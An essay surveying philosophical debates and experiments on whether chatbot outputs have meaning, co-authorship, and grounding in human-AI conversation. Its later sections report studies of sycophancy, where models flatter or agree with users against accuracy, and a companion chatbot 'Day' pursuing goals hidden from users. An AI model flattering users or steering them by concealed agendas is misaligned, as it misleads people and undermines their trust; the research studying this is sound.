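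Cappelen and Dever treat the links as evidence, not as definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, although he could be innocent. Similarly, they accept that fluent conversation could mislead us, but they say Bender and Koller's octopus shows only that. They also argue that mistakes don't show that a model has no mind, since children make things up constantly.

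Cappelen and Dever argue that if we accept that a chatbot answers questions, we shouldn't deny that it knows anything. Teachers infer knowledge from correct answers, they say, and exams would be pointless if that inference failed. But a teacher who learns that a student copied every answer stops making that inference, so it matters how the answers came about. Cappelen and Dever say their conclusions don't depend on ChatGPT's inner workings, though they can allow that copying would count as contrary evidence. Millière and Buckner report that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, which rules out simple copying, but there may be other ways to produce correct answers without knowledge.

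### Whether "answering" assumes the conclusion

A more basic objection is that anyone who doubts that a model means anything will also deny that it answers questions. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge this problem, noting that a prosecutor can't prove that Jones murdered Smith by introducing that very claim as evidence. They reply that nearly everyone without a theory to protect describes ChatGPT as answering questions, that sceptics probably have the same reaction and suppress it, and that no starting point will persuade everybody.

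For those who want an argument, Cappelen and Dever offer one about reliability. People judge that chatbots say things, and people are excellent at telling what has a mind. Cappelen and Dever would put the success rate well over 99 per cent. But that record comes from encounters with people, dogs, trees and refrigerators. Until recently hardly anything without a mind could keep up a long conversation, so the record gives little evidence about whether people would notice if something that could do so had no mind.

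One early test was ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. Cappelen and Dever agree that it had no mind, and say that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. They cite a vice-president who typed to it without knowing it was a chatbot and, after four sentences, replied "this is ridiculous" and asked to talk in person. But the vice-president still seems to have thought that a person was replying.

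They have better evidence that people mean what they say about chatbots. Someone who calls their refrigerator angry will take it back when challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will probably stand by it. These exchanges are invented but plausible. However, people will also insist that a road sign told them where to turn. If "told" and "answered" mean only that the output was relevant and informative, the observations are hard to deny, but they don't show that chatbots have beliefs and intentions. They would show this if the words implied a mind, but sceptics dispute that chatbots tell or answer anything in that sense.

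### Where the debate stands

In a survey they call "opinionated", Millière and Buckner conclude that the dispute over whether outputs have meaning depends on background theories of what gives words meaning. Better performance by a new model won't settle the dispute alone, because people with different theories disagree about what counts as evidence. Millière has taken part in the debate himself, as a co-author of the argument about further training.

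Experiments bear more directly on the claim that models have beliefs, and the results Millière and Buckner report are mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong reasons to think that models represent things internally, but a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt, which counts against stable beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, small programs that try to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance when the statements were negated. This failure of the method doesn't show that the models lack beliefs. Patrick Butlin argues that a system can count as an agent if it learns to choose outputs that help it reach a goal. But designers set the goals of most such systems, so he doubts that they have desires in the fuller human sense.

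The case that a model's words refer is therefore stronger than the case that the model is a full agent, mainly because it needs fewer assumptions.

### How a user can misread a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot outputs "This solvent is inflammable", and the user, who thinks "inflammable" means "fireproof", puts the bottle next to the stove. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the user merely chose a bad interpretation. An externalist can say, as most people would, that the user misread the sentence. On this view, it meant that the solvent catches fire easily, just as it would have if a chemist had written it, regardless of how the user interpreted it.

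The two versions of the view differ on how the user could check what the sentence means. If only the words have meaning, the user can check by finding out how other English speakers use "inflammable", and the chatbot's explanation has no special authority. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the model also meant something by the sentence, and a follow-up such as "I meant that it burns easily" is evidence of what it meant, as it would be from a person. That evidence is weak if the model's answer depends on how the user words the question.

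A reader can also understand a sentence correctly without having a reason to believe it. Luke's text has a definite meaning but is false. When a chatbot outputs "Your friend sounds hurt", the user may understand it perfectly and still have little reason to accept it, since the chatbot may have based it on one short text message. Even if the sentence is true, the user has to decide what to do.

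## The view that user and model make meaning together

A user who reads "Your friend sounds hurt" in a model's reply may type back, "Maybe, but she's always like this." The model's next answer depends on that remark, and the user's next thought may depend on the answer. Several philosophers conclude that the user and the model produce the meaning of such an exchange together. They agree on little else, and some deny that a model can mean anything.

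### Authorship that was never single

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, argue that humans never had full control over what they wrote, as people assume when they worry that ChatGPT will take authorship away from humans. A language influences what its speakers think, and writing tools change how people compose. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a first draft thinks by deciding what to ask for instead of by writing sentences. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel therefore count humans, language and technology as co-authors. The humans include the developers and the company, which decides what texts and meanings to leave out.

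This makes co-authorship very common. If English and a typewriter are co-authors of a letter, then a chatbot is a co-author whether it contributed a comma or the whole argument, even though the writer's control depends on which it contributed.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel also offer a more radical account, based on two French theorists. Michel Foucault argued that texts came to have authors only in modern times, when people wanted someone to hold responsible for them. Roland Barthes held that readers, not writers, give a text its unity. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think ChatGPT creates this situation, since its texts have no identifiable author. They argue that such texts can still make sense because words get their meaning from their relations to other words, as in a dictionary.

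They acknowledge that this goes further than co-authorship, because it gives up the idea of an author altogether. It also changes where meaning is thought to come from. If readers make the meaning, and the user is the only reader of a chatbot's answer, then the account comes close to the view that only people supply meaning.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel respond to the worry that without authors there would be no standards. They argue that people can negotiate standards of truth and meaning together and keep renewing them, and that ethics should start from our responsibility to others. This explains how there could be standards without authors, but not who should apologise when a letter that a chatbot drafted hurts someone.

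### The model as an interpreter

The philosopher Don Ihde used the term "hermeneutic relation" for cases where a person learns about the world by interpreting what an instrument shows. A radiologist, for example, reads an X-ray film much as other people read a page. In Ihde's account, the human does the interpreting. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren (2024), in *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations*, argue that ChatGPT interprets as well, and they call it a "hermeneutic agent".

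They contrast ChatGPT with a thermometer. Mercury expands in the heat, and a person works out what that means. ChatGPT relates a prompt to what it has learned from its training data, and so adds a layer of interpretation before the user sees anything. Its answer about the friend's message, for example, already contains the interpretation "hurt". When they asked an image generator for the inner workings of language models in a surrealist style, it returned four pictures, and the prompt had left most of their content open. The user then interprets the output in turn, so on this view user and model determine its meaning together.

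Hongladarom and van der Vaeren describe their account as speculative, and their standard for taking part in making meaning is low. They say ChatGPT meets it because it turns text into further text that is coherent enough for everyday use. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a program could do that without interpreting anything. They also argue that denying ChatGPT this role reduces it to a printed book. But a calculator isn't like a book either, since it gives answers that nobody wrote down in advance, and few people would say that it interprets sums.

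They have a better reply to the objection that ChatGPT has no senses. Scholars often make sense of things they know only from reading, so direct experience of a subject can't be necessary for interpreting texts about it. However, scholars have had direct experience of many other things, and that experience may be what allows them to understand what they read.

### One agent, changed by a machine

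Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that models are autonomous agents, yet think that models could change human agency more deeply than any earlier tool. They start from three conditions that are each necessary for agency and jointly sufficient:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least maintains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: because the system could fall apart, some things are good or bad for it, so its norms come from its own organisation.
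- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, and regulates them according to those norms.

A bacterium meets all three. It builds its own membrane, sugar sustains it while poisons damage it, and it swims towards the sugar. A hospital patient has norms too, but a nurse provides the care, so being cared for is not something the patient does.

A language model fails the first condition because people build and maintain it, and nothing it does contributes to its survival. It fails the second because engineers choose the measure of error that training reduces. Barandiaran and Almendros think it only partly fails the third. A model does nothing until it gets a prompt, but each output becomes part of its next input. Developers use this to have models plan, operate other software and write themselves further instructions, so a model partly directs its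 own activity.

The conditions come from theories that tie the mind to a living body. The authors accept that someone who thinks of the mind as information processing could comfortably call a model an agent, so their verdict is only as well supported as the theories behind it.

They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton". An automaton carries out operations without human help but can't set its own norms. The chatbot is an interlocutor because it can carry on a conversation, and also because it stands between the user and a vast amount of other people's writing, like a library that talks. The model has no purpose of its own, but its text is purpose-structured, because people with purposes wrote what it learned from, and purpose-bounded, because further training keeps the text within limits that people find sensible.

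Barandiaran and Almendros explain why talking to a chatbot feels like talking to someone by comparing it to an imaginary conversation with an absent friend, in which a person supplies the friend's side. A chatbot's words come from outside the user, but the user still imagines someone behind them. Barandiaran and Almendros call this imagined partner a ghost. The experience of conversation is genuine, even though only one agent is involved.

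They distinguish three ways in which technology can add to a person's agency. In assisted agency, the user asks for something, such as a French summary that a five-year-old could follow, and the machine carries out the request as a subordinate might. In extended agency, a person thinks with the help of something passive, such as a notebook or a potter's clay, and still organises the activity.

They coined the term "midtended" agency for the third form, in which an outside system that can itself generate text or images intervenes in someone's thinking as it happens, and the person takes the result as their own. Their main example is autocomplete that draws on a writer's earlier documents. A writer working alone does both the writing and the rereading, going back and forth between them and sometimes thinking, "That isn't quite what I meant." With autocomplete, the rest of a sentence may appear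 before the writer has settled on it, and the writer may recognise it as theirs without ever having formed it.

This is the most precise of the joint accounts about control, because it identifies the moment when a user could lose some of it. But when a suggestion feels right, the writer may be unable to tell whether it matches what they were about to say or replaces it. Finding out requires a comparison with people who wrote without suggestions.

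### Co-construction blindness

Ximenes argues that people misunderstand their own part in what a model produces, without claiming that the model is an interpreter. In what she calls co-construction blindness, users fail to see that their own messages, stored history and metadata helped shape an output, and so they treat it as an independent assessment. She says the usual notices about checking answers treat users as "on" the loop when they are "in" it.

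She thinks all users are unaware by default that they helped to write the answer, because nobody tells them. Knowing a lot about a subject doesn't help, since users need to know how models produce text. Even programmers may not know this, because their tools hide the mechanism.

A mistaken belief does more damage when the person who holds it has authority, which Ximenes calls "asymmetric epistemic vulnerability." A famous scientist, for example, can publish the mistake, and other people will rely on it. Ximenes wants companies to tell users plainly and repeatedly that they are co-authors, and designers to find ways to show people, as they type, how their input is shaping the answers.

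Her criticism of the notices is right about users who check an answer by asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?", since they don't get an independent second opinion. But someone who helped produce a text can still check it against something outside the conversation. If a chatbot gives the year of a battle, the user can look it up, no matter who shaped the answer. So the advice to verify is incomplete rather than false. It helps least when there is nothing to look up, as when someone asks whether their novel is any good or what a friend was feeling.

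### Richard Dawkins and "Claudia"

Ximenes's main example is Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist and well-known religious sceptic. In *When Dawkins met Claude*, an essay for the website UnHerd, Dawkins (2026) described long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He argued from the popular form of the Turing test, in which we may consider a machine conscious if we can't tell it from a person after long and searching questions. Claude had produced a sonnet on the Forth Bridge in seconds, then others in the styles of Keats and Kipling. Dawkins asked what more it could possibly take to convince people that such machines are conscious.

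Dawkins's conversations with Claude also became personal. He gave it the text of a novel he was writing, and its comments impressed him so much that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" According to a passage quoted in the Church Times, he named this particular Claude "Claudia" and the two "sadly agreed" that she would die when he deleted the file of their conversation. Hunter (2026) reports in the Daily Mail article *Is AI already conscious?* that when Dawkins asked Claude about its experience of time, it called this possibly the most precisely formulated question anyone had ever asked about its existence. Dawkins wondered whether a being that could produce such a thought could be unconscious.

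The case suits Ximenes's argument because Dawkins supplied the name, the novel and the questions about an inner life, which all became input to Claude's later answers. Dawkins then treated those answers as evidence about what Claude was like. In an open letter to Dawkins in *This View of Life*, Mishra (2026) likewise says that Dawkins and Claude built a small metaphysics of identity and mortality together.

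Yet the case supports less than Ximenes claims. She says Dawkins concluded that Claude was conscious, but Rationale's *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?* (2026) points out that he did not express certainty. His outburst about the novel sounds like a conclusion, but when Hoskin asked him in November 2026 whether he still believed it, he answered, "I don't know," and said he had perhaps been foolish to stick his neck out (*Dawkins's leap of faith*).

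The conversation may not have been what persuaded Dawkins. Hoskin notes that Dawkins had suggested fifty years earlier, in *The Selfish Gene*, that consciousness might arise when a brain's model of the world includes a model of itself, and that computers might reach that point. The sonnets didn't depend on any rapport between Dawkins and the language model, since anyone could have asked for them. To show that his input misled him, someone would have to compare his conversations with others in which a different user, or Dawkins in a neutral mood, raised the same questions.

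Ximenes calls the outcome a "structural inevitability", but a single public case can't establish that. The case also doesn't clearly support her claim about authority. Dawkins's fame spread his argument widely, but it also brought prompt criticism from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dawkins's friend, the biologist Jerry Coyne. An unknown user who privately came to the same belief might never have heard an objection.

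### A model's account of its own deference

Ximenes also claims that models defer to people whose work was in their training data. Her evidence is a conversation that she, not Dawkins, had with a model. She proposed that an inflated ego and a subservient machine explained the whole affair. The model's reply was that this was possible, but that an elderly man who had spent decades in hostile debates might instead have found a patient reader. When she objected that the model had been rather defensive of him, its reply was that it had, probably because he was a respected intellectual in its training data.

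She takes this as deference happening in front of her and infers a loop: Dawkins's books shaped the model, the model's output validated Dawkins, he published the validation, and future models will train on it. But the model's statement about the cause is weak evidence. It appeared only after she had accused the model of being defensive, so by her own theory she helped to write it. Treating it as a finding about the model is the mistake she calls co-construction blindness. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren are more careful. They declined to count ChatGPT's statement that it had no true understanding as evidence, because people had trained it to describe itself that way.

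The model's first answer may not have been deferential, since mentioning a second explanation for someone's behaviour is reasonable. Describing Dawkins gently to a third person is also different from flattering Dawkins himself. Ximenes proposes a much better test, in which models get identical questions attributed to people of greater or lesser prominence.

### Where the history is kept

Ximenes also writes that a model builds an increasingly accurate picture of its user, but this is true only where the product keeps the history. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to the hero of *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. Using a model does not change it. Dawkins understood this about "Claudia", whose history was in a file he could delete.

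This gives users a partial remedy. If they doubt an answer, they can switch off any stored memory, start a new conversation and ask the question again in neutral words. The old conversation won't affect the new answer, but the model's training still will, so an error that comes from training may well recur.

### The objection that nothing is at stake for the model

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, reject the idea that a model could be a partner in making meaning. They work in enactive cognitive science, which explains the mind through the activity of living beings that must keep acting to survive. On this theory, language is something people do together, and written words are only one trace of it. Birhane and McGann argue that people who make grand claims for models falsely assume that a language is a complete thing a model could capture, and that the data contain everything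 essential about it.

Birhane and McGann name three features of human language that models lack. The first is embodiment. When words fail, two people can fall back on shared experience, such as by pointing at something or trying it out together, but a user and a model have no such common ground. The second is participation. People in conversation constantly help one another along, and they cite research that found a request for clarification about every 84 seconds. The third is precarity, meaning that speakers have something to lose. Someone can lose a friendship or a job over a clumsy remark, whereas nothing is at stake for ChatGPT in what it outputs.

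Birhane and McGann illustrate all three with "algospeak", the coded vocabulary that people use on social media to get past automatic filters. Users write "unalive" for "dead" and call sex workers "accountants". They invent these words because they badly need to discuss these subjects, and other users understand the words because they share the same situation. Birhane and McGann expect that a model could swap words if prompted, but would not do so out of a need to keep a conversation going.

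In their view, a model is no more a collaborator than a sculptor's clay is. Barandiaran and Almendros, who also draw on enactive theory, argue nearly the opposite. They say that clay already guides the potter's hands and thoughts, and that a model does far more than clay because it is active. The two papers can both be right, since clay affects the shape of a pot without having a stake in it.

The education writer Stephen Downes disputes the paper's description of the opposing side, saying he knows nobody who thinks models are complete with respect to language or data. If he is right, that part of the argument applies to few people. The argument about stakes doesn't depend on that description or on how well models perform. Some of the paper's other evidence does depend on performance, such as a ChatGPT conversation from April 2023 that became incoherent, and it is weaker now.

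### Whether fluent text is a problem for the theory

*Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that the success of language models is a problem for enactive theory. The theory's supporters had long held that a system could use language competently only if it was a sense-maker, a being to whom things matter from its own point of view. Models now use language competently without having a living body. So either they are sense-makers, or competence with language doesn't require sense-making.

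The paper rejects the second option because it would undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience. It proposes instead that models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker with a technological body, and that enactive theorists should work out which parts of sense-making depend on organic life.

Birhane and McGann could accept the second option while giving up less than this suggests. They compare models to aircraft, whose flight explains little about how hummingbirds fly. Even if a machine produces fluent text without living through anything, it doesn't follow that people do too. But enactivists who argue this way must give up the prediction that such machines could not be fluent, and with it some of the evidence for their theory.

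Durt gives a third answer in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*. He distinguishes a text's context, its place in human life, from its "co-text", the words around it. Models work only on co-text. He argues that they make up remarkably well for the missing context because the patterns they use come from people who were making sense of things as they wrote. On this account, competent text does require sense-making, but the people who wrote the training data did it. This avoids the dilemma without making the model a sense-maker, and it fits the comparison with a library that talks.

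### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that user and model make meaning together has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, both affect what the exchange conveys and what the user takes from it. In the strong version, both are participants in meaning, so each also means something by what it contributes and works with the other to correct misunderstandings.

Ximenes speaks of co-authors but needs only the weak claim. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel's idea of co-authorship is also closer to the weak claim, since they extend it to language itself, which nobody considers a conversational partner. Barandiaran and Almendros accept the weak claim and deny the strong one. Hongladarom and van der Vaeren come nearest to asserting the strong claim. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* would remove one obstacle to the strong claim but wouldn't establish it, because a being can make sense of its surroundings,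 as an insect does, without making sense of anything together with us.

The weak claim matters more for users' control over their own beliefs and words, since influence doesn't require meaning. Experiments can test it in both directions. Fong and colleagues have already used scripted follow-up questions to show that a user's side of a conversation can change a model's answers. To test whether the answers influence users, studies need to compare what people write, believe or decide after seeing a model's suggestions with what people do without them. If the two groups didn't differ, that would count against the weak claim for that kind of use. Studies that deliberately give people wrong answers can show whether the influence persists when users have good reason to resist it.

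Evidence on the strong claim has to come from how models behave when understanding breaks down, specifically whether they ask what the user meant and whether they keep a well-supported reading when the user merely repeats an objection. Anyone who, like Birhane and McGann, regards repair as a mark of participation would count poor results against the claim. Good results would not convince them, because they also require a body and something to lose, which no test of conversation can supply. Experiments on sycophancy bear on both claims, in opposite directions. If a model's answers shift readily to agree with the user, the user is doing more to shape them, but the model less resembles a second participant with something of its own to contribute.

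## How far user and model adapt to and check each other in conversation

The three views lead to different expectations about conversations with a chatbot. If only people supply the meaning, the user must do all the real checking. Fenoglio holds that no experiment can count against his version of this view, but experiments can still show how much work it leaves to the user. If a model's words have meaning of their own, they have it however the conversation goes, so this view implies little about how user and model will affect each other. Cappelen and Dever's bolder claim, that ChatGPT has beliefs, gives some reason to expect its answers to stay the same when a user states an opinion without giving evidence. But people with beliefs also flatter, so changes in its answers would be only weak evidence against the claim. If user and model make meaning together, each should influence the other,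 and in the strong version of this view they should also notice and repair misunderstandings.

### How a user's framing changes the answer

Suppose two people describe the same quarrel in the same detail. One ends with "I was right to walk out, wasn't I?" and the other with "I was wrong to walk out, wasn't I?" A chatbot that agrees with both is showing sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic if it would have answered the same content differently had the user taken a different stance. Changing an answer because of new evidence or a good argument doesn't count.

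Researchers therefore keep the facts fixed and vary the words around them. *SyPS* (2026) presents the same personal dispute twice, once after a neutral instruction and once after the user admits that some people think they are in the wrong. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) varies how users state a claim, and cites an earlier finding that an opinion introduced with "I think" produces more sycophancy than the same opinion in the third person. That finding fits the small difference Yuan and colleagues found between first-person and third-person stories.

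In November 2026, Naveed and Fain measured sycophancy in four versions of GPT-5.4-mini in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version was told to put accuracy first and to hold its position unless the user gave evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic version was told to be supportive and to criticise only gently, and the hard-sycophantic version was told to agree even when this made its answers less accurate.

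The baseline version agreed with the user's stated view 72 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the subject, where 50 per cent would have been neutral. The table shows some other results, in per cent.

| Version | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both sides of one conflict | Correct after repeated pressure | Correct on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20.3 | 19.4 | 81.9 | 53.0 |
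| Baseline | 50.5 | 24.6 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 58.8 | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.6 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 71.6 | 62.7 | 8.7 | 53.6 |

Naveed and Fain's figures on conflicts come from 1,591 disputes, each told once from each side. In about a quarter of them, the baseline version decided that whoever was telling the story had done nothing wrong. Some quarrels have no guilty party, which may explain part of the objective version's 19 per cent, but it can't explain the rise to 63 per cent when only the instructions changed.

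The last two columns are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of questions. Still, all four versions did about equally well on neutral questions, and the instructions made a very large difference only когда a user pushed back. So a user's influence over an answer depends partly on instructions the user normally can't see.

Naveed and Fain also had the model comment on poems, arguments and mathematical work. When the user said they really liked the piece, the baseline version's feedback became more positive in 95 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. When the user claimed to have written it, the figure was 80 per cent. A writer who mentions that a poem is theirs and then takes the praise as an independent opinion is making the mistake Ximenes calls co-construction blindness. They would do better to paste in the poem without comment. These figures come from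 one small model, and another model judged most of the answers, so the rates for other chatbots may well differ.

### What people noticed when a chatbot agreed with them

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to the four versions. Each person discussed three proposals with the chatbot: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions averaged between three and four exchanges.

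People rated the objective version's respectfulness at 3.66 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the hard-sycophantic version, and they trusted it less than the baseline. But they rated the baseline about the same as the two sycophantic versions, so nothing in their ratings suggests that they could tell ordinary agreeableness from a chatbot instructed to agree regardless of the facts. This evidence is indirect, because the ratings covered respect, trust and satisfaction, but not whether the chatbot was flattering them. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

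Participants' opinion ratings changed in about 37 per cent of the discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The objective version may have reduced people's confidence, which fell in 14 per cent of its discussions, compared with 4 per cent for the baseline, though the evidence for this difference is weaker after accounting for the number of outcomes Naveed and Fain tested.

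Another 198 people wrote two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those with the soft-sycophantic version about 7. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in every group, and their final quality didn't differ significantly between groups. So flattery did no detectable harm here, but short complaints are easy to write and leave little room for improvement.

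Sycophancy may be riskier when a user asks about a personal conflict, such as a friend's curt message, than when the user wants help polishing an email. Naveed and Fain cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that sycophantic answers about personal conflicts made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

### When a chatbot proposes what a word means

The model's influence on the user is harder to measure than the reverse, because people can change their minds for many reasons. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) tried to observe this influence as it happened. They draw on symbolic interactionism, a sociological theory that people create and keep revising the meanings of things through their dealings with one another. In two studies, they had a chatbot propose what "good" or "memorable" means and observed how people responded.

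In the first study, 20 participants aged 18 to 24 each talked with a fully scripted chatbot to choose a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The chatbot proposed that "good" meant "thrilling", and 15 of the 20 agreed. The chatbot then reported that the friend's social media showed a passion for baking, and mentioned a sourdough class that was "not a thrilling activity". Of the 15 who had agreed, 12 chose the class.

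Habibi and colleagues interpret this as a shift in what "good" meant to the participants. But someone who had always thought a good outing was one the friend would enjoy could also have chosen the baking class without changing their definition. People changed their plans because of a fact about the friend, which they might equally have heard from the friend's sister. If the chatbot's definition of "good" had any influence, it was in the first step, when 15 people accepted "thrilling", and most of them soon dropped it.

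The second task gives even less support to the idea that people absorb a chatbot's definitions. The chatbot proposed that a memorable party was a crowded one, and all 20 participants disagreed. Nine said that a memorable party is one with close friends or few people. The chatbot then told participants that the family member they were planning for preferred small gatherings. Sixteen took this into account, but it confirmed what many of them already thought.

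In the second study, 16 people aged 18 to 44 talked freely with a language model instructed to draw out their definition, challenge it with a social conflict, propose a compromise and sum up. One participant first described a memorable party as one that celebrated his own achievement. After the model suggested a party for a best friend's marriage, he began to think about whether a party was welcoming. Another said the conversation made her think about what really resonated with her. Others found the model "forcing" or "assertive". Only 11 people completed the final survey. Seven of them felt the model had followed their definitions and four felt it hadn't. The average ratings didn't differ significantly from neutral.

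These studies show that a chatbot can get people to reconsider a word they would normally use without thinking. They don't show how often ordinary chatbots do this, since the model had instructions to provoke conflict. Neither study had a control group, so they also can't show whether a questionnaire with the same prompts would have worked as well.

### A month of conversations with "Day"

Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, followed people for longer, using a companion chatbot they built called "Day". Twenty-two adults from more than a dozen countries talked to it for nearly a month on average, exchanging about 170 messages each. Before each session, one language model used the whole chat history to write a profile of the user, a list of memories, and goals for the next conversation. A second model then wrote Day's messages. One participant had told Day that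 she drank coffee every day although she disliked it, and called it "liquid responsibility". Exploring what this ritual meant to her became one of Day's goals.

Participants knew that Day was a chatbot that imitated human behaviour, but they didn't know about its goals or the two strategies Yun and colleagues had given it. Under the "vertical" strategy, Day kept digging into a topic even when the user tried to avoid it. Under the "horizontal" strategy, it followed the user's cues, got "bored" and changed the subject. The strategy depended on the date, and 18 of the 22 participants encountered both. In a 40-minute interview at the end, participants reread their conversations, saw excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's goals and its profile of them.

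Twelve participants said they had changed their behaviour because of Day's messages. One began using exclamation marks because Day did, and another stopped sending it nonsense because he felt he was being mean to someone. One man and his girlfriend went to a bookshop that Day had suggested. People also resisted. One participant answered Day's questions with her own so that, as she put it, Day would work for her and not the other way round.

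Sixteen participants thought Day had adapted to them as well. Day's messages did depend on theirs, and it often matched their tone or language. But after seeing the hidden strategies, 11 reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn. One person had believed that Day "learned I didn't want to go deeper", but the horizontal version never went deeper with anyone. Day also kept calling a participant's partner her "boyfriend" after she asked it to say "partner" instead. It said "partner" felt too formal, though she had far more right than Day to decide what to call him.

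The study also shows why a sense of control is poor evidence of actual agency. One participant, who understood the technology fairly well, said he had never felt he lacked control, yet in every session the chatbot had goals he couldn't see. He may still have been right about how much those goals affected him. Yun and colleagues relied on what people said in interviews and had no comparison group, so they can report that people felt influence and sometimes acted on it, but not how much their beliefs or choices changed. Most participants were also young, and Day had instructions to present itself as a human friend, which ordinary assistants usually don't do.

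### How people check that they understand each other

Two people can influence each other in conversation and still misunderstand each other. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out a theory of how people normally prevent this. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) summarise it in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. Common ground is what the people in a conversation both know or assume, and know that they share. Grounding means adding to it by making sure that each has understood the other.

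Suppose someone texts a friend, "Let's meet at the café at six." The friend writes back, "The one by the station?" The first person answers, "No, the one opposite your office," and the friend replies, "Got it." In the theory's terms, the first message is a presentation, the question is a request for clarification, the correction is a repair, and "Got it" is an acceptance, which makes the place part of their common ground. The friend could also have accepted by replying, "I'll book a table there," since a relevant next remark also shows understanding.

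People check their understanding only until it is good enough for the current purpose, a standard Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion. Pilots and air traffic controllers check much more carefully than people discussing the café, because a mistake could kill people rather than send someone on an unnecessary walk. People also try to keep their joint effort low. Sending a vague message and waiting for a question may be less work for both than composing a perfect message.

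Because of that effort, "the café" may be enough for these two friends a week later. Brennan and Clark later called such an understanding a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular people about how to refer to something. It is a small, clear example of meaning that two people have made together, because nobody else could tell from the words alone which café they meant.

### Whether models ask, confirm and repair

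In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) found that language models produced fewer grounding acts than people and tended to presume common ground instead of building it. In 2025 they analysed logs of conversations between people and models, and again found that the models initiated grounding far less often than the people did. Early grounding failures also predicted worse performance later in the conversation.

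More recent models check more, but their checks often have little to do with whether there is a misunderstanding. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pictures of 12 baskets that have no obvious names. A "director" saw the baskets in a certain order and described them by text message. A "matcher", who had the same 12 pictures and four extra ones, had to put the 12 in that order. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets. The 89 pairs covered every combination of people and GPT-5.2 in the two roles.

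The human pairs behaved as the theory predicts. Their accuracy rose from about 80 per cent to over 90, while they used fewer words each round. By the third round, one pair had settled on "scary rodent" for one of the baskets. No other kind of pair became significantly more accurate:

- When the model described and a person matched, accuracy began at 85 per cent and fell by about 15 percentage points a round.
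- When a person described and the model matched, accuracy began lower than in any other group and didn't improve, and the pairs needed far more words and turns than any others.
- When the model played both roles, accuracy fell from 92 per cent to 77, and the pairs used about three times as many words as people did.

As matcher, the model typically repeated the director's entire description, and in some sessions it asked for confirmation at the end of every turn. Sometimes it placed the wrong basket even after the director's answer had corrected a mistake. When the model was the director, human matchers who asked it to clarify sometimes gave up.

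Part of the decline occurred because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds, which is a simpler problem than failing to understand a partner. Zeng and colleagues had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning so that it would respond quickly. When they paired two copies of the model with reasoning set to low or medium, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent in all four rounds. They saw no sign of grounding in these runs, since accuracy didn't rise steadily and the messages stayed long. But a pair that starts above 90 per cent has little room to improve, and they ran each setting at most twice. Their main result is therefore strong evidence about a fast model without reasoning, but weaker evidence about models in general.

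Poelitz and colleagues used a similar puzzle with 40 people and an older model, GPT-4.1. A "helper" who could see a target pattern told a "worker" which four of 24 pieces to place and where. Half the helpers could also see the worker's board. Pairs in which the helper couldn't see it used about as many words as the others, asked for clarification and made repairs less often, and completed fewer patterns correctly. When two people do such a task together, they normally make up for the helper's missing view by talking more.

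Some of their transcripts show what went wrong. One person couldn't tell whether they had placed a piece correctly and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next piece. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, but in the next puzzle the model placed the same piece unrotated, and the person had to correct it again.

People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. When GPT-4.1 was the worker, its software needed a number for each piece, so its messages contained labels such as "ID 10". People first saw these numbers in the model's messages, and some soon began giving instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This resembles a conceptual pact, except that nobody negotiated it. These people adopted the model's labels, probably because that seemed the safest way to get the right piece, and sometimes had to remember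 which number went with which picture. The model kept repeating long descriptions that a person would soon have shortened to a name like "the checkerboard".

### What an assistant's memory keeps

Misunderstandings last longer when a chatbot stores notes from earlier conversations. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, which can take actions such as sending messages as well as producing text. In its main example, an assistant proposes to decline all future sales pitches on the user's behalf. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and moves on to something else in the other. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

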